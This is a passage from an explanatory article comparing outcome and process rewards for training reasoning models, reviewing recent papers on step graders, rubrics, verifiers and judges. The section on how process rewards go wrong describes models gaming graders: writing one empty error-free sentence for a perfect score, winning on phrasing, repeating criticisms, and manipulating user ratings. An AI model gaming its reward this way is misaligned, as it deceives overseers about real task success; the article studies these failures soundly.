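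*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer small model. Outcome-only training raised the model's score for locating errors by 13.9 points when it reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, but by only 0.7 points when it gave the verdict immediately.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with showing that supervising steps can be highly effective in mathematics. Human experts labelled every step in their dataset, PRM800K, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as a source of good labels but too costly to extend easily. A cheaper method is to have a model continue the solution many times from a given step and grade the step by how often it reaches the right answer. But this again rewards invalid steps that happen to lead to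 the right answer. Once a model has struck out the 6s in 16/64, nearly every continuation will give 1/4, so the step gets a high grade.

### Combining the two grades

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how existing rewards treat lucky answers in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*. They sorted a model's solutions by whether the reasoning was valid and whether the answer was right, then scored them with an outcome reward and two models trained to grade steps. Right answers reached by invalid reasoning scored about as high as fully correct solutions, and wrong answers reached by valid reasoning scored about as low as solutions that failed on both. This is true by definition for the outcome reward, so the finding is that the step graders did it too. One of them had trained on the human labels in PRM800K, so such labels don't entirely prevent the problem.

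Even with a perfect grader, the result depends on how the grades for reasoning and answer are combined. In the table, sound reasoning and a right answer are each worth 1.

| Solution | Outcome only | Process only | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Near miss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsound, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

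Multiplying the answer score by the reasoning score removes the reward for lucky guesses, but it also gives no credit for sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Adding the two scores gives that reasoning some credit, but if they are weighted equally, a lucky guess gets just as much.

Real graders make mistakes. Let *h* be the chance that the grader approves sound reasoning and *f* the chance that it approves unsound reasoning. Suppose the reward requires both a right answer and approval, and the grader's mistakes don't depend on the answer. A sound attempt then earns the reward with probability α*h* and an unsound one with probability β*f*. The theorem of Wen and colleagues implies that training favours sound reasoning when α*h* is greater than β*f*.

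Suppose a shortcut is always right and sound reasoning is right 90% of the time (α = 0.9). Outcome training favours the shortcut. If a grader also checks the reasoning and approves 95% of sound traces, α*h* is 0.855, so training favours sound reasoning as long as the grader rejects more than 14.5% of the shortcut's traces. That isn't a demanding standard, but the grader has to keep meeting it while training rewards whichever unsound traces it approves, which tends to raise *f*. If *f* reaches 1, the shortcut's lead is 0.145, compared with 0.1 without the grader, because all the grader's rejections now fall on sound reasoning.

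### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues had found many unsound solutions in their small outcome-trained model, so they built a grader to prevent them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, aimed at the types of false positive they had identified. For instance, a rubric might require a solution to check that a quantity isn't zero before dividing by it. Gemini then used the rubrics to give a range of solutions scores from 0 to 10, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict those scores. This model's scores then replaced the outcome reward during training.

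This needs one Gemini call per problem to write the rubric, plus the calls that produce the example scores. The researchers estimate that having Gemini grade every step directly would take about 200 calls per problem.

On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems the model solved with a right answer and approved reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The gap between this score and ordinary pass@1024 narrowed from 31.2 points to 21.3. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more chances for mistakes.

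Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly, though a manual check found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. Taking the best of 1,024 attempts also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it approves 5% of unsound solutions and a problem has 30 of them with the right answer, there is a 79% chance that it approves at least one. This affects both models, so the improvement is more trustworthy than the 62.6% figure.

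The small grader detected false positives better than the alternatives the researchers tried, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.38 for an existing step grader. Still, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks to were false positives.

### Reasoning that survives a disturbance

*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* proposes a reward for reasoning that holds up under counterfactual changes. The model divides its trace into passages. At the end of each one, the training program takes the network's activations, adds a little random noise several times, and measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers move. If *d* is the distance between the probabilities before and after, the reward for stability is the average of

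e^(−*d*²/τ),

where τ sets how quickly the reward falls. It is 1 if the noise changes nothing. A second term compares the size of the activations before and after, and is meant to stop empty passages from earning a reward. The program adds both to the outcome reward.

The noise changes the network's activations, not the question. A model that has memorised 30 as the answer to the sticker question will probably keep favouring 30 when its activations shift slightly, so recall could earn a high reward for stability. Adding noise is more like rewording a question than changing its true answer, and it doesn't test sensitivity.

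The second term also seems too weak for its purpose. The paper scales the noise so that its expected squared length is a fixed fraction *c*² of the activations' squared length. The ratio is then 1 + *c*² on average for every passage, whether or not it contains a key deduction.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% after ordinary GRPO, and used about 1.2 times as much compute. But accuracy doesn't show whether fewer of the right answers were lucky.

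### Proofs that a model marks itself

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so its reward has to come from judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with proofs that experts had graded 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then grade it, and rewarded the verifier more the closer its grade was to the expert's.

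This is outcome grading again, now applied to the verifier. A verifier could correctly give a flawed proof a 0, cite a fault it had invented, and still earn the full reward. So the researchers trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. This raised the average quality of the fault lists, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

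The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of its own grade × quality of its self-assessment.

The table assumes that the quality of the self-assessment is 1, which is generous when the model overlooks a fault.

| Proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
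| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0.00 |

This gives a model an incentive to report failure. Its best way to get a higher reward is to find and fix the faults in its work before submitting.

Expert labels were the main expense, and in the last two rounds of training Shao and colleagues replaced human labelling entirely with an automated process. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof got a low grade if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the fault lists, and a 1 if no run found a genuine fault.

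For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times before revising any. Experts who marked the results found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

Repeated checks are good at catching faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a fault only 5% of the time, that fault has about a 4% chance of passing 64 independent checks. But repetition doesn't help with faults that the verifier never detects, and since one model now does both the writing and the checking, it may well make mistakes that it can't detect. The experts' marks are therefore much better evidence than the 64 passes.

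Self-assessment has also had some success on multiple-choice questions. In *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote eight answers to each four-option question about a recording, and a recent copy of the model compared their reasoning in pairs. These comparisons supplemented the outcome reward. The copy was also given the recording, so it could reject reasoning that cited a sound that wasn't there. The trained model's accuracy on one test was 76.1%, compared with 74.6% for a similar model trained on outcomes. Another outcome-trained model had a reported score of 75.8%, so the benefit may be small.

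### Judges rewarded for their reasons

Training can also reward a model's reasons for picking the better of two responses. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 compared the lengths, while o3-mini favored the response because it was labeled "Under 100 Characters".

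The researchers split human judges' explanations into separate reasons and had a model list its own reasons in order of importance. Another model paired matching reasons from the two lists, using each reason at most once. The reward for the reasons is their *average precision*, which is higher when matching reasons come early. Suppose the human gave four reasons, and the first and third on the model's list match two of them. The share of the model's reasons that have matched so far is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third. Adding these and dividing by the human's four reasons gives a reward of about 0.42. If the matches had come fourth and fifth, it would be about 0.16. The model receives this reward only if it chose the right response.

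Before training, a judge recovered about 25% of the human reasons. Outcome training, which rewarded only its choices, lowered this to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. Outcome training also increased the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. The combined reward reduced that share almost to zero. It also led to better choices than outcome training. The larger of two models averaged 84.6% accuracy on two benchmarks with the combined reward, compared with 80.3% with outcome training.

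The method needs people to write down their reasons. According to the paper, models can't replace those people yet, since even the best model recovered only about 40% of the reasons. The method also doesn't reward a judge for noticing a real fault that the human missed.

### How process rewards go wrong

When a grader is the only source of reward, a model may learn to score well instead of solving the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems, using only an existing step grader's scores as the reward. The scores rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, they reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from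 phrasing.

Another grader checked for wrong steps, and the model learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem. The sentence contained no mistakes, so it got a perfect score. The model had little to gain from real attempts because the problems were far too hard for it. An outcome reward would have given the empty answer no credit.

Combining the two rewards doesn't always prevent this. In their January 2026 work on model-written critiques, Wang and colleagues at first rewarded a critique for covering the points a human had made, so the model listed far too many points. They switched to a score that also penalised extra points, but after long training the model began repeating the same criticism. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Their remedy was to instruct the grader to check for repetition, which they could do only after someone had noticed the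 problem.

Rewarding only the reasons can also lead to answers that don't match them. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* left out the outcome reward, the judge's choices stopped agreeing with its reasons.

The opposite danger is that a grader marks down good reasoning it doesn't recognise. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a very small model for each step that matched a reference solution. For the sticker question, a reference might calculate 6, 18 and 30. A model could instead divide 48 by 8 to get 6, work out that Mia keeps 8 − 3 = 5 parts, and multiply to get 30. This method is sound, but the 5 matches nothing in the reference, so the model loses a third of the reward. Mang and colleagues designed their rubrics to accept any valid method, but acknowledge that a fixed grader may undervalue new methods as the model improves.

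### When the outcome is enough

Outcome rewards have an advantage when the check is trustworthy, because such a check is hard to game, whereas a step grader is itself a trained model with errors to exploit (*VeriGate*, 2026). Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete measure of success exists. In their study, it required only one to four tokens of human input per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. They add that it suits mathematics unusually well because bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other settings a bad step can improve the measured outcome. For example, a model that aims to satisfy its users could raise its ratings by manipulating them.

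Some recent comparisons also favour outcome grading. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained reward models on outcome labels, step labels or both, and scored them on three tasks.

| Labels | Choosing a finished solution | Guiding a solution step by step | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
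| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |

Step labels alone were worse for choosing solutions and much worse for guiding them, even though they might seem well suited to guiding. They helped most with finding errors, where using both kinds of label worked far better than using either alone.

Palandye and colleagues got more mixed results. Rewarding only the steps gave 63.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 53.8% for rewarding only the answer. But on a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's traces were valid, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model. This is probably because each matching number earned a reward, so the model wrote long traces full of numbers that didn't fit together. The paper's abstract describes the step-rewarded traces as more valid, which contradicts its own table. A reward weighted 90% on the steps and 10% on the answer gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid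 traces. Reversing the weights gave 49.3% accuracy, lower than rewarding only the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that final-answer rewards teach models to guess and check, because guessing always scores better than giving up, and that training should penalise this behaviour. The paper presents this as a conjecture and doesn't test it. Guessing and checking can also be a sound method. Substituting *x* = 5 into an equation can prove that 5 is a solution, though not that it is the only one.

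### Choosing a reward

Improving the outcome check is often easier than grading the reasoning. For example, removing the answer options from a question eliminates most of the rewards for guessing that *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes, and no grader has to read the reasoning. A process reward is worth the extra work when the outcome check can't be made good enough, or when people will rely on the steps themselves.

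| Task | How luck earns a reward | What to reward | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable answers | Guesses, or cues in the options | An open answer if possible; otherwise a right choice among shuffled options, multiplied by a grade for the reasoning | Plausible arguments for a guessed option |
| Open numerical answers | Memory, or a pattern that happens to hold | The answer, on fresh problems; add a rubric if people will use the steps | Rubrics that mark down unfamiliar methods |
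| Code | Gaps in the tests | Passing the tests, with the effort spent on better tests | Tests that accept only one way of writing the program |
| Proofs | Convincing prose that hides a gap | For formal proofs, the checker's verdict on a statement that someone has compared with the problem; for others, a verifier's grade, with a second check on the faults it reports | Faults that the writer and the verifier both miss |
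| Judgements | An even chance of choosing the better of two responses | The right choice, multiplied by agreement with human reasons | Good reasons that no human listed |
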